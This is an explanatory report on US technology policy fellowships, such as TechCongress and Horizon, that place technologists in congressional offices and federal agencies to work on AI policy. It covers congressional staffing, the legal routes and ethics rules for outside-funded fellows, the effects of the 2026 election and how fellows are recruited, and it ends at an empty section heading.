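# Placing technically trained fellows in government to build AI policy capacity

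## What placed fellows are and why governments use them

Technology policy fellowships put engineers, scientists and other specialists into government offices for a year or two at an outside organisation's expense. In Washington, a nonprofit usually recruits the fellows, gives them some training and pays them, while a member of Congress, a congressional committee or a federal agency decides what they work on. Two nonprofits, TechCongress and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, supply many of the fellows who work on artificial intelligence (AI). TechCongress places people only in Congress, while Horizon also places them in federal agencies and think tanks.

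Victoria Houed applied to TechCongress in 2019 hoping to work on consumer protection, and ended up working in the office of the Speaker of the House. In an interview for Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes*, she recalled working in 2020 on a bill to bring broadband to underserved parts of the country and helping to write an antitrust report on digital markets. She found that a member's committee, seniority and place in the leadership mattered more than whether the member had good ideas. After the fellowship she moved to the Commerce Department to work on AI policy, and in 2025 she helped start the Recoding America Fund, a nonprofit that tries to make government work better.

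### Who counts as a placed fellow

A placed fellow is a person who works full time in a government office for a fixed term while an outside organisation pays all or most of the salary. The sponsor is the organisation that selects, trains and usually pays the fellow. The funder is the foundation, company or individual whose money the sponsor spends, and the host office supervises the fellow's daily work. For Houed, TechCongress was the sponsor and the Speaker's office was the host.

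One organisation pays a placed fellow while another directs the work, and most disputes about fellows arise from this arrangement. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces Horizon's call for its 2027 fellows, under which Horizon provides the salary and benefits and the host organisation supervises and directs all of the work.

Lobbyists also bring an office information it needs, but their clients both pay them and direct their work. *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, published by the news site Transformer, put lobbying spending in 2025 at $26 million for Meta, $16.5 million for Google and $6 million for Anthropic and OpenAI together. A critic may still suspect that a fellow lobbies for a funder from inside the office. Settling that would take evidence about particular fellows and funders, showing whether the host actually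 directs the work.

Permanent hires draw a government salary and have no sponsor. The title "fellow" does not reliably distinguish placed fellows from permanent hires or trainees. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is recruiting an "AI fellow" for the Congress that begins in January 2027. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign...*, reported that this appears to be the first time a House member has directly recruited someone to work only on AI. If Moran's office also pays the fellow, as Irwin's account implies, the job is an ordinary staff post with a fellow's title. The Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, run by the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, trains people who already have jobs in Congress or the administration and does not place fellows.

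An outside adviser can leave after making a recommendation, but a placed fellow has to stay while colleagues cut it down to something that can pass. Lars Erik Schonander has done both jobs. At the Foundation for American Innovation, he briefed congressional staff on technology, and he told Roll Call that it felt odd to recommend policy without having worked on Capitol Hill. He then spent a year as a TechCongress fellow with the Senate Small Business Committee, where he helped draft proposals to renew a multibillion-dollar programme that funds research in small companies.

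Placed fellows most closely resemble company secondees, who remain employed by a firm and normally return to it. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, for example, encourages people in industry to take year-long secondments into the public sector. A Horizon or TechCongress fellow may well have come from a technology company, but a nonprofit pays the fellow's salary, and the fellow need not have a job at the company to return to. The distinction is less clear when companies fund the nonprofit.

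### How Congress staffs itself

Staff in Congress work mainly in personal offices, committees and support agencies. Each member's personal office deals with constituents, the press and the member's own bills. Each committee has its own staff, who prepare hearings and draft legislation in its field. Support agencies serve the whole of Congress. Technical knowledge mostly passes from committee staff to personal staff. As Irwin describes it, committee staff write briefings and personal staff adapt them to the member's priorities.

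The best long series of congressional staff counts covers the House and comes from *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (Petersen 2023), a report by the Congressional Research Service, the agency that answers members' research questions. Petersen counted staff largely from House telephone directories, which may omit some people and list others who have left. Until 2019, he estimated the personal-office figures from a sample of 45 offices. The totals are therefore approximate, but these flaws could not have produced the drop in committee staff between 1994 and 1995.

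| Year | Members' personal offices | Committees | All House staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 6,556 | 1,891 | 8,831 |
| 1994 | 7,284 | 1,947 | 9,891 |
| 1995 | 6,502 | 1,258 | 8,724 |
| 2023 | 6,680 | 1,170 | 9,247 |

The House has a few hundred more staff than in 1977, but the growth was in the staff of its central officers, who run services such as computing and security. Committees, where staff can specialise most, lost more than a third of their people in a single year and never regained them. A member's personal office has about fifteen staff, and the House caps it at eighteen permanent employees plus up to four part-time or temporary ones. Only about eight of the fifteen work in Washington, including those who manage the member's diary and talk to reporters. In such an office, AI is one of several subjects a staff member covers. When Irwin wrote in October 2026, no House member appeared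 to employ anyone who worked only on AI.

Among the agencies that support Congress, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes, the Congressional Budget Office estimates what bills will cost, and the Congressional Research Service writes background reports and answers questions. *Congressional staff*, an encyclopedia article that relies on C-SPAN, puts their staff in 2000 at about 3,500 people at GAO, 747 at the Research Service and 232 at the Budget Office.

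Congress used to have another agency just for technology, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972. A committee chair would request a study, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, would approve the result. The committee received the full report, and every member could get a summary. The studies ranged from quick reactions to long analyses that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. By Transformer's count, OTA produced about 750 reports in 23 years. Congress closed it in 1995, during Newt Gingrich's drive for smaller government, and committee staff fell by a third the same year. OTA then cost $22 million a year, about $45 million in today's money.

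GAO has rebuilt part of OTA's capacity through its Science, Technology Assessment and Analytics team, which it set up in 2019 and has since expanded from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, has long argued for a stronger Congress. He told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks a new OTA would now cost closer to $100 million a year.

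A placed fellow does not replace the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). OTA worked for committees, and later Congresses could still use its reports. A fellow works for one office and leaves after a year, taking most of what they learned with them. Fellows also reach few offices. TechCongress placed ten in personal offices in 2026, and Congress has more than 500 of those.

House offices do not simply hire specialists partly because their budgets are limited. Each member runs the office from a single annual allowance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Members' Representational Allowance* (2026), Congress provided $660.0 million for these allowances in fiscal year 2010, cut the total three years in a row, and did not exceed the 2010 figure again until 2022, when it raised the total by 21 percent. Individual allowances have not changed since 2023. The formula gives every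 member $1,434,751 for staff pay, or about $95,000 per person in an office of fifteen. Members may spend more than this on staff by moving money from other categories. Still, paying one person $130,000, the base salary for a mid-level Horizon fellow in the 2027 call, would take 9 percent of an office's staff budget.

The evidence on staff turnover is weaker than its reputation suggests. Around 2000, the minority members of the Committee on House Administration wrote that personal staff earned much less than comparably educated workers elsewhere, which led to high turnover and short tenures. The passage, which the Congressional Research Service reprints, is a quarter of a century old, gives no turnover rate, and comes from members who wanted larger allowances. The majority party hires most committee staff, so they also turn over when control of a chamber changes, and those dates are public.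 *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers that month, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The choice of most committee experts therefore passes to the other party in January 2027.

Few technical people join government unprompted. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a report by the charity evaluator Founders Pledge, puts the share of new AI PhDs who enter government at under 1 percent and attributes this to slow hiring and low pay. The report is meant to persuade readers to donate to Horizon, and its measure is narrow because many useful technologists have no doctorate. Still, its general point matches what people on the Hill describe. Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, told Transformer that staff come to him saying their boss wants to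 do something on AI but has given no further direction. In June 2026 the same staff had to read a draft federal AI law of nearly 270 pages.

These offices lack technical capacity, meaning a government body's own ability to understand a technology and judge claims about it without relying on outsiders with a stake in the outcome. An office without this capacity can still get plenty of information about AI from company-sponsored briefings, but it cannot easily tell which parts to distrust.

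### From the AAAS fellowships to Horizon

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society, sent its first few fellows to Congress in 1973 and later extended the programme to federal agencies. The programme is by far the largest discussed here, with thousands of alumni. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, runs a narrower one that brings medical professionals to Congress for a year.

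Travis Moore copied the health version when he founded TechCongress. He had worked for six years for a Democratic House member and, he told Roll Call, found himself "increasingly underwater as tech issues popped up", with few experts to call. When he tested the idea in 2013 and 2014, people in Washington liked it, but people in Silicon Valley doubted that anyone would give up a technology salary to work five days a week in a congressional office. Even so, TechCongress has placed nearly 140 technologists since 2015, according to *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* by Khan, who manages programmes there.

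TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists fifteen fellows in the class of 2026 by name and office. Roll Call reports sixteen, but the list is the better source. Ten fellows went to personal offices, five in each chamber, and five went to House committees. Eight work for Democrats and six for Republicans, and the fifteenth is working on a project to improve how the House Appropriations Committee runs. Nine of the fifteen job descriptions mention AI, alongside subjects such as export controls, data privacy and the electricity grid. A funder who cares only about AI is therefore also paying for six technology fellows whose job descriptions don't mention it.

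Horizon's history starts in 2019, when Remco Zwetsloot was helping to recruit staff for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. He met many people who knew the technology well but had no policy experience. Hiring them was a gamble, and it was easier to teach policy people the basics of AI. As he explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he had almost no programmes to send the technologists to, and no nonprofit of his own through which to start one. Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, agreed to house a trial. The foundation is financed mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and was an early backer of OpenAI.

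The trial was the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship. In January 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for a class of fifteen, or about $191,000 per fellow including training and administration. According to the grant record, five of the fifteen went into government: to Senator Martin Heinrich's office, a Senate Commerce subcommittee, the Pentagon's policy office, the Department of Health and Human Services and the federal cybersecurity agency. The other ten went to think tanks, university centres and advocacy groups, including Brookings and the Carnegie Endowment. These ten may have influenced policy, but they were not placed fellows as defined above.

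Horizon became a separate nonprofit in 2022, with launch grants from Open Philanthropy, and the fellowship moved with it. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year. It still places some fellows at think tanks. Under the 2027 rules, junior fellows, who typically have less than three years' work experience, can be placed only at think tanks. A fellow can also spend a first year at a think tank and a second in Congress or an agency, or the reverse.

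Published totals for Horizon differ because they count different people at different dates. Founders Pledge gives "50+" on an undated page that is evidently the oldest source. The most careful figure is in a January 2026 job advertisement, Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), which lists more than 80 fellows placed full time since 2022 and 35 more due for training and placement during the year. "Since 2022" suggests that Horizon counts Open Philanthropy's fifteen fellows as its own. The same advertisement also describes the fellowship as helping "100+" experts into roles, which is consistent with the other figures only if it includes the 35. The 2027 call, from July 2026, describes a community of more than 100 fellows and alumni.

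If all 35 fellows found hosts, Horizon had placed about 115 people by the end of 2026. Reaching 150 would require counting either another class of the same size, chosen but not yet at work, or people from Horizon's other programs, such as the 60 or more in its part-time Career Accelerator, who get mentoring and grants but no placement. None of these totals, including the 80, separates government offices from think tanks, so anyone who wants to know how many technologists Horizon has put into government would need to ask for that number.

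### Immediate help and a lasting stock of people

Sponsors have two aims. The first is to quickly give an office a capable person for work it would otherwise do badly or not at all. Zwetsloot's example is a fellow who helped run the Department of Health and Human Services' programme of free home COVID tests and masks, from a new office that might have struggled to find staff. The second aim is to build a lasting supply of skilled public servants, who learn how government works during the fellowship and then stay, in the same office or another. A move into a permanent government job after the fellowship is called a conversion. Khan's essay ends with TechCongress's hope of a "durable pipeline" of technical talent on Capitol Hill.

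Horizon leans towards the second. Its job advertisement describes the core goal of the fellowship and the accelerator as getting as many people as possible to make "career transitions into technology policy work". That goal mentions neither the host's needs nor government, so a fellow who goes on to a think tank meets it without adding anything to any agency's own technical capacity.

These aims can conflict. An office with a bill to finish wants the most experienced person available, even one who will certainly return to industry in a year. A sponsor trying to build a lasting pool of technical staff in government wants people who will accept a government salary for the next decade. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon tries not to pay so much that it attracts people who would later refuse such a salary. That is sensible for building the pool, but it probably makes it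 harder to recruit the most experienced people for immediate work.

Kosar likes fellowships, especially when they persuade technical people to stay in government, but he asks why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise when "the legislative branch can just hire it itself". The sponsors mostly agree with him about the long-term goal. Moore says that the expertise "needs to live in-house", and Zwetsloot calls fellowship programmes "not a long-term solution by themselves". They disagree with Kosar about what to do until then. The programmes prolong the shortage they exist to relieve if free fellows let Congress put off paying for its own experts, but shorten it if former fellows become those experts or convince their bosses that an office needs one. GAO's science team doubled while fellows were arriving every year, so free help has not stopped Congress from building its own capacity.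 This is weak evidence, since nobody knows what Congress would have built without the fellows.

How to weigh the two aims also depends on how soon advanced AI will arrive. People with short timelines expect AI that can do most of the work of human experts, or automate AI research, within a few years. They will value a fellow's work in the host office in 2027 far more than the senior post the fellow might reach in 2037.

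## Choosing the host office and the legal route

The best host for a sponsor often depends on whether it wants to help government quickly or wants its fellows to stay in government. The host also determines which law applies, because federal agencies, the House and the Senate have separate rules for people paid by outsiders.

### Four kinds of host

Sponsors publish where their fellows work, but not how results differ between kinds of office. The comparison below is therefore based on each host's powers and on individual placements, and its timings are approximate. A committee's ranking member is its senior member from the minority party.

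| Host | What a fellow can influence | How fast | Who supervises | What tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal office | One member's bills, amendments, letters and questions at hearings | Days for a letter or question, often years for a law | The member, through senior staff | The fellow covers too many subjects, or the member has little power over AI |
| Committee | Hearings, investigations and the text of bills in its field | Weeks for a hearing, months or years for a bill | The chair for majority staff, the ranking member for minority staff | An election changes which party is in charge |
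| Executive agency | Rules, licences, grants and purchases | Weeks to years | A federal manager | Entry is slow, or political leaders set the work aside |
| Think tank | Published analysis and informal advice | Weeks for a paper | The think tank | Nobody in government uses the work |

Committee jobs can be much narrower than jobs in personal offices. According to TechCongress's 2026 list, Stephen Duraiswamy works for Representative Matt Van Epps, a Tennessee Republican, on science, space, cybersecurity, energy, the environment, financial services, trade and education. Alexander Koch, on the majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, works on export controls and semiconductors. A job like Koch's is usually the better choice for a specialist who wants to use what they know.

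A personal office can still be the better choice when its member is writing the relevant bill. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is reworking a federal AI bill called the FRONTIER Act and may advance it without her Republican co-author. Her new version would leave stricter state laws in force, expand safety incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models. Trahan has a TechCongress fellow, but his published job description covers consumer protection and privacy. A sponsor that cares about AI should therefore ask what the fellow will work on as well as which member is offering the placement.

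Some offices also want a technologist to work on their own systems. In Senator Mark Warner's office, Evan Straka's job includes developing AI tools that help staff research and track information. This work may well make Congress more capable, but it is not advice on AI policy.

An agency can act without a vote, sometimes within a month, and few fellows in Congress will see their work take effect that quickly. On October 29, 2026, The New York Times reported US intelligence concerns about a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that is a major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia. Within four weeks, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that let Chinese developers rent computing power on restricted chips. It also put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed firms.

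The same case shows how little control agency staff may have over their cases. According to the Times, Commerce agents had investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure. Either way, senior officials can take a matter away from a fellow in an agency, who, unlike a fellow at a think tank, normally cannot publish a paper about it.

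A think tank gives a fellow time to learn a subject and the freedom to publish, without the restrictions of working inside government. But because the fellow stays outside government, a think tank makes most sense as preparation for a government placement or as somewhere to work while waiting for one.

### Federal agencies and the Intergovernmental Personnel Act

Agencies can borrow staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), a 1970 law that covers exchanges with states, local and tribal governments, universities and some nonprofits. The current text is in the U.S. Code title *Government Organization and Employees*. The employee must agree to the assignment, which can last up to two years. The agency head can extend it by up to two more.

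Companies cannot lend their employees this way, but a nonprofit can if one of its main functions is to offer advisory, research, educational or development services to governments or to universities concerned with public management. Under the implementing regulation, eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), each agency certifies the nonprofits it borrows from. The nonprofit submits its articles of incorporation, bylaws, proof of tax status and evidence of what it does. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, explains in its *Intergovernment Personnel Act* that certification is permanent and that other agencies can accept it, so a new sponsor needs to persuade one agency first.

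The person being lent must also qualify, which is harder for fellows. The regulation requires at least 90 days in a career position with the lending organisation, and OPM excludes students in research or teaching assistantships and similar temporary jobs. Under the 2027 call reproduced by Binghamton University, Horizon starts paying a full-time salary when the placement begins, so a new fellow would not yet have spent 90 days in a career position there. The call does not name the legal authority that Horizon's agency fellows use. A university can much more easily lend a scientist who holds a permanent post there.

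An agency can give the person a temporary federal appointment, with a federal salary, or take them "on detail", in which case they remain employed by the lending organisation for most purposes. Under the U.S. Code, the agency may take a detailed employee with or without reimbursing that organisation. If the person's salary is below the federal rate for an established post, the agency must make up the difference. OPM advises the organisation that benefits more to pay the larger share, but leaves the split to negotiation. For a placed fellow, the suitable arrangement is a detail for which the agency pays little or nothing.

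The regulation requires a written agreement before the assignment starts, and that agreement should set out how the fellow will be supervised. A fellow may run a project and assign work to colleagues but may not rate or discipline federal employees. Either side can end the assignment at any time, ideally with 30 days' notice, and it ends automatically if the fellow stops working for the sponsor. The sponsor therefore keeps some power over the fellow even when the agency directs every task, because dismissing the fellow would also remove them from the agency.

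Federal ethics law, including several sections of the criminal code, applies in full to people on detail. They may not represent anyone else before the government, disclose confidential information, or take part in a matter in which they, their family or an organisation they are connected with has a financial interest. For a fellow, such organisations would include the sponsor, but not obviously a foundation that funds the sponsor and has no other tie to the fellow.

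Section 209 of the criminal code forbids officials to take a salary from outside government for their government work. The IPA applies that section to people on detail but also lets their employers keep paying them, so the sensible reading is that Congress meant to allow the employer's ordinary salary. A bonus tied to the assignment, or a separate payment from a funder, would be much harder to defend. A sponsor that adds stipends to the salary, as Horizon does, would be wise to have the agency's ethics lawyers approve the whole package in writing.

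OPM's guidance is the bigger obstacle for sponsors that want fellows to move into permanent government jobs. OPM tells agencies that they should not offer permanent jobs to people on these assignments and that the programme is not a way to change careers. It also says the agreement should guarantee the person a comparable job to return to. But Horizon's stated goal is to help people change careers, and most of its fellows presumably have no job waiting for them at Horizon. The IPA was designed for temporary assignments, so it suits a professor who will return to the university far better than an engineer who hopes to stay in government.

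The IPA does not appear to cover placements in members' offices or committees, although press accounts sometimes describe it as a legal route onto Capitol Hill as well. The Act's definition of a federal agency includes executive agencies, military departments, the courts and several legislative bodies, among them the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office and the long-closed Office of Technology Assessment. It does not mention the House, the Senate, their members or their committees. OPM may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but its regulation repeats the statute's list and adds none. OPM could in principle extend the list by a separate decision, though a senator's office has little in common with listed bodies such as the Library of Congress or the Botanic Garden.

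A technologist could therefore use the IPA to join the Congressional Research Service, which is part of the Library of Congress, but not a committee that the Service advises. The mistake may come from a different law that lets committees borrow executive-branch employees. The *House Ethics Manual* (2022) puts the limit on these loans at a year and notes that no comparable provision covers personal offices.

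### House and Senate rules on outside pay

Congress allows fellows paid by outsiders as an exception to a general ban. In 1977 a House commission concluded that it was improper for a private company or anyone else to pay for the House's official business, and the House then prohibited "unofficial office accounts". According to a 1990 letter reprinted by the House Ethics Committee, the ban covers free labour as well as money, since an office benefits from either. The letter exempts internships and fellowships that mainly educate the participant and do not give special interests an undue advantage.

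Fellowships in Congress thus depend legally on the idea that fellows come to learn, though sponsors mostly justify them by the expertise fellows bring. A fellow can both learn and contribute expertise, and training and mentoring help to show that the education is real. But an office that takes a fellow purely to fill a vacant staff job has a weak legal case. In the Senate, the supervising senator decides whether a programme is mainly educational, and that senator also benefits from the free help.

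The House definition of a fellow does not fit the newer programmes well. It describes someone in a mid-career education programme who still receives their usual pay from a sponsoring employer, which fits a company scientist on leave better than someone who quit a technology job to join TechCongress. The Senate's definition is broader. A Senate Ethics Committee guide for office administrators (2021) includes anyone with a fellowship from an outside body such as a foundation.

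House offices may choose their fellows but may not raise money for programmes that place fellows with them. They should not give a fellow duties that would directly or indirectly benefit the sponsor, the fellow's employer or anyone else the fellow is affiliated with, except by broadening the fellow's knowledge. In the ethics manual's example, the Science Committee may accept a drug-company scientist for a year while the company pays her, if she does not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company.

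The House tells fellows to follow the same conduct rules as its employees, but acknowledges that it cannot technically enforce those rules against non-employees. It recommends that offices get a written promise of good behaviour, and members may be held responsible for what fellows do in their name. The Ethics Committee has acted against members over outside help. In the 106th Congress (1999–2000), one member admitted letting his former chief of staff manage his schedule and advise him for eighteen months after she resigned. That case did not involve an established fellowship, but it shows that the committee treats unpaid staff work as a serious violation.

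The Senate requires more paperwork. Under the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, anyone from outside government who works there full time for more than 90 days in a year must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. After four weeks, the supervisor must also report who pays the fellow and how much, then update the report every quarter and when the fellow leaves. These reports are public.

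The Senate's conflict rules are also the only ones of the three sets that plainly extend to a sponsor's funders. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* bars a fellow whose pay comes mainly from a single company, individual or industry from working on issues related to that funder's interests. A stricter version later in the same guidance covers any outside entity that funds the programme. Neither version defines an interest. A chipmaker clearly has one in export controls, but it is harder to say whether a foundation has one in AI legislation because it gives money to reduce the risks of AI.

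Highly paid fellows must disclose their finances too. For 2025, the Senate required a financial disclosure report from fellows who worked there more than 60 days and were paid at a rate of at least $150,160 a year. Horizon's senior fellows, who start at $190,000, would be well above that. Its mid-level fellows get $130,000 in salary, a $17,000 stipend in place of benefits and $3,000 for professional development. If all of this counts as pay, they fall $160 below the 2025 threshold. The threshold changes each year, so a sponsor should check it before the fellow starts.

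Senate offices have not always followed these rules. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog that itself places fellows in Congress, reviewed Senate forms from 2016 to 2018 in *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*. About 14 percent of the reports did not name the source of the fellow's income, and a similar share left out the amount. POGO also compared the forms with a public directory of AAAS alumni. Of 230 Senate placements between 2008 and 2018, only 30 percent had both required forms on file, though the share rose to 50 percent for the 26 fellows in the 2017–2018 class. Some of the missing forms may have been lost or filed under another name, but that could hardly explain a gap this large. The data are eight years old, and offices may have improved since.

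In one of POGO's cases, the American Nuclear Society paid Benjamin Reinke, a fellow with relevant knowledge, $60,000 while he worked for the Senate energy committee in 2016. He helped with an energy bill that would have opened federal sites to privately funded experimental reactors, and the society endorsed the bill. POGO could not establish which sections he had worked on, and the society said it kept its distance from fellows and followed the rules. Reinke later joined the committee's permanent staff. An office naturally wants a nuclear specialist to work on nuclear power, but that is also the subject in which a nuclear society is most likely to have an interest. Sponsors of AI fellows face the same difficulty whenever their money comes from people with a stake in AI policy.

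Public reporting would help outsiders judge such cases, but the Senate form covers only the fellow's immediate source of pay. A Horizon fellow could correctly name Horizon and leave out the foundations that fund it. POGO found no equivalent reporting in the House. Ten of TechCongress's fifteen fellows in 2026 went to the House, so for most of the class the public has to rely on what the sponsor chooses to publish. Some sponsors adopt stricter rules of their own.

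### What the 2026 election changes

A fellow on a congressional committee works for one party's side of it. Of TechCongress's five committee placements in 2026, two were with the Republican majority, two were with the Democratic minority, and the list gives no side for the fifth. When Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027, they will gain the committee chairs and with them control of the agenda.

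The election is good news for fellows on the minority staff. Rae Moar works for Democrats on the House Oversight Committee, and Yalini Prabhakaran works for Democrats on the Judiciary Committee. In 2026 Democrats could ask questions and draft alternatives, but they could not decide what the committees did. From January they can call hearings, choose bills and issue subpoenas, and they will need more staff. Incoming chairs have promised investigations of AI companies, chip exports and government surveillance. Fellows already known to a new chair's staff will have an advantage when those jobs open, but they will compete with experienced Democrats who stayed away while their party was out of power.

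The position is reversed for a fellow on the majority staff. Koch and Hope Mango both work for Republicans, Koch on the Foreign Affairs Committee and Mango on the select committee on competition with China. In November Brian Mast, the Foreign Affairs chair, released records showing that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. From January a Democrat will decide what that committee investigates. The Republican side will have fewer jobs to offer, and departing staff with years of service will want them. It may especially welcome a fellow who costs it nothing, but the fellow is less likely to get a permanent post at the end. The new House must also decide whether to keep Mango's committee.

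TechCongress fellowships last about a year, so for the class of 2026 the election will mostly affect who gets hired afterwards. It matters more to sponsors choosing hosts for 2027. Placing fellows with the new majority makes sense if they want to work on investigations or hearings, where the chair can act alone. It makes less sense if they want to help pass a law. The Democrats' Senate majority is four short of the 60 votes most bills need to get past a filibuster, and they are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto. Any major AI law in the next two years will therefore need Republican support, and Republican offices will need people who understand what they are being asked to support.

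The House also has not settled which committee will handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI. By November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. A sponsor can do little about this beyond not promising a fellow that a particular committee will lead, and agreeing in advance with the host on what happens if AI moves to another committee. A personal office avoids part of the risk because its member remains in office, though the member's influence may rise or fall with the party's.

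In the Senate, committee budgets change later than the chairs do. Under rules the U.S. Senate published in 2017, committee spending authority ran from March 2017 through February 2019, and most committees had to report their budget requests by January 31. On that calendar, the new chairs of 2027 would spend January and February under budgets the old Senate approved. The Committee on Rules and Administration handles committees' budget requests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Funding*, and it too will have a Democratic chair. A fellow whose salary comes from outside the Senate can start before the new budget arrives, so early 2027 is an unusually good time to offer a fellow.

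A committee fellow also needs new paperwork when a different senator takes over their side of the committee. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025) lists the chair as supervisor of the majority's committee staff and the ranking member as supervisor of the minority's. The outgoing supervisor should report the end of the fellow's service within a week, and the new one should start a fresh series of reports. Because POGO found so many forms missing, the sponsor would be wise to check that both supervisors have filed.

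### Agency placements after the 2025 cuts

The midterms leave the Trump administration in charge of the agencies, where the greater upheaval came in 2025, when the administration shrank the federal workforce through a hiring freeze, paid resignations and mass dismissals. The first large dismissals were of probationary employees, mostly people in their first year or two in a job. In March 2025 the General Services Administration closed 18F, a team of technologists who helped other agencies build software.

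An outside salary protects a fellow from a cut to the agency's payroll, but the fellow can still lose a supervisor, a team or a project. Moving from a fellowship to a permanent agency job became riskier, because a former fellow who had just done so would usually have been on probation, and so among the easiest people to dismiss. Sponsors' published totals do not show how many placements the cuts prevented.

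Horizon still sought to place people in agencies. Alongside its 2027 fellowship, it advertised an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, with a July 2026 deadline, to put experienced professionals into executive-branch offices as soon as possible. This fellowship was for people with government or policy experience, who would need less preparation. The advertisement is evidence that Horizon expected agencies to want help, but not that they accepted it.

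The government has also started recruiting technologists itself. In December 2025 OPM announced US Tech Force, which plans to hire about 1,000 technologists, many of them early in their careers, for two-year terms in federal agencies. Technology companies signed up as partners and agreed to consider participants for jobs afterwards. Because the government pays them, Tech Force members are not placed fellows. As announced, the scheme was mainly for building and modernising systems, so it competes with sponsors for engineers more than it replaces policy advice. It has considerable appeal for engineers who want to work in an agency, because it avoids the IPA's 90-day rule and any question about who funds the salary. Conflicts of interest are still possible, since some members may hope to work for the partner companies later.

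### Schemes outside Washington

Comparable programmes elsewhere differ mainly in who pays and whom the fellow serves. The California Council on Science and Technology places scientists and engineers with doctorates in the state legislature for a year, much as AAAS does in Congress. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology takes doctoral students, usually funded by research councils, for about three months to write briefings for the whole of Parliament. The European Commission borrows "seconded national experts", most of whom come from national governments that keep paying their salaries. Because the British and European schemes rely largely on public money, they avoid most worries about private funders, although an expert on loan from a national government may still be loyal to it.

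## Recruiting, training and matching fellows

Horizon and TechCongress both take most of a year to turn an applicant into a working fellow. Horizon trains fellows while they keep their current jobs and pays them a salary once they start with a host. TechCongress brings its fellows to Washington in January, pays them from the start and then helps them find an office. The dates below come from Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship* and TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*, except the June deadline, which comes from Khan.

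| Step | Horizon, 2026 cohort | TechCongress, January 2027 cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Applications close | August 28, 2025 | June 25, 2026 |
| Selection | Most offers by the end of November 2025 | Eight to ten weeks |
| Training | January to March 2026, remote and part-time, then a weekend in Washington | Three weeks in Washington from early January |
| Matching | April and May 2026 | The next three weeks, or longer |
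| Work with the host begins | Usually summer 2026 | February or March |
| Term ends | After six months (junior) or twelve, with a possible second term | October (early-career) or December (senior) |

A TechCongress fellow has to leave a job and move to Washington before knowing which office they will join, while a Horizon fellow can keep a paid job elsewhere until a host makes an offer. Horizon's arrangement is safer for anyone with a family to support, but it means doing about ten weeks of training on top of a job.

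Because TechCongress matches fellows with offices after the fellowship starts, fellows also spend part of it interviewing. According to TechCongress (2026), the class of 2026 interviewed with offices throughout February and March, so an early-career fellow whose term ends in October works in an office for only seven or eight months.

TechCongress used to take two smaller classes a year, in January and June. Its *Fellowship Recruitment and Selections* explains that it tried a single January class in 2024, partly to improve the experience for fellows and to give its staff time to plan. It has kept to January since. A single class is easier to run, and every second year it arrives just as a new Congress is hiring. But an office that loses its technology adviser in April has to wait until the following January for the next class.

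### The call for applications

Many suitable people never apply because they assume they need government experience. Khan says TechCongress responds by talking openly about self-doubt and publicising the backgrounds of past fellows, many of whom had never worked in government. It also pays $500 to anyone who nominates a successful candidate from an underrepresented group.

Neither sponsor publishes recent application numbers. *Bringing Tech Talent to the Halls of Congress* (Bannan, 2021) quotes TechCongress founder Travis Moore as saying that each round drew 200 to 300 applications. TechCongress's *Announcing Our 2025 Fellows* calls the round for that class of fourteen its most competitive yet. If applications had merely stayed at the earlier level, TechCongress would have accepted 5 to 7 percent of applicants.

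Even so, TechCongress has struggled to reach its target class sizes. After the Knight Foundation gave it $2.5 million, it aimed for 24 fellows a year. TechCongress (2025) set a target of 20 for 2026. TechCongress' *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs* records a further, not widely advertised call for applications to that class. Sixteen fellows arrived in January. TechCongress has not explained the shortfall, which could reflect a lack of money, too few strong applicants or late withdrawals.

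The Horizon Institute for Public Service has grown from a first class of 15 fellows to 35 in 2026. In its January 2026 job advertisement, it named staff capacity as the biggest obstacle to growing further. A new sponsor should probably hire people to run selection and matching before it spends much on advertising.

### Early-career or senior people

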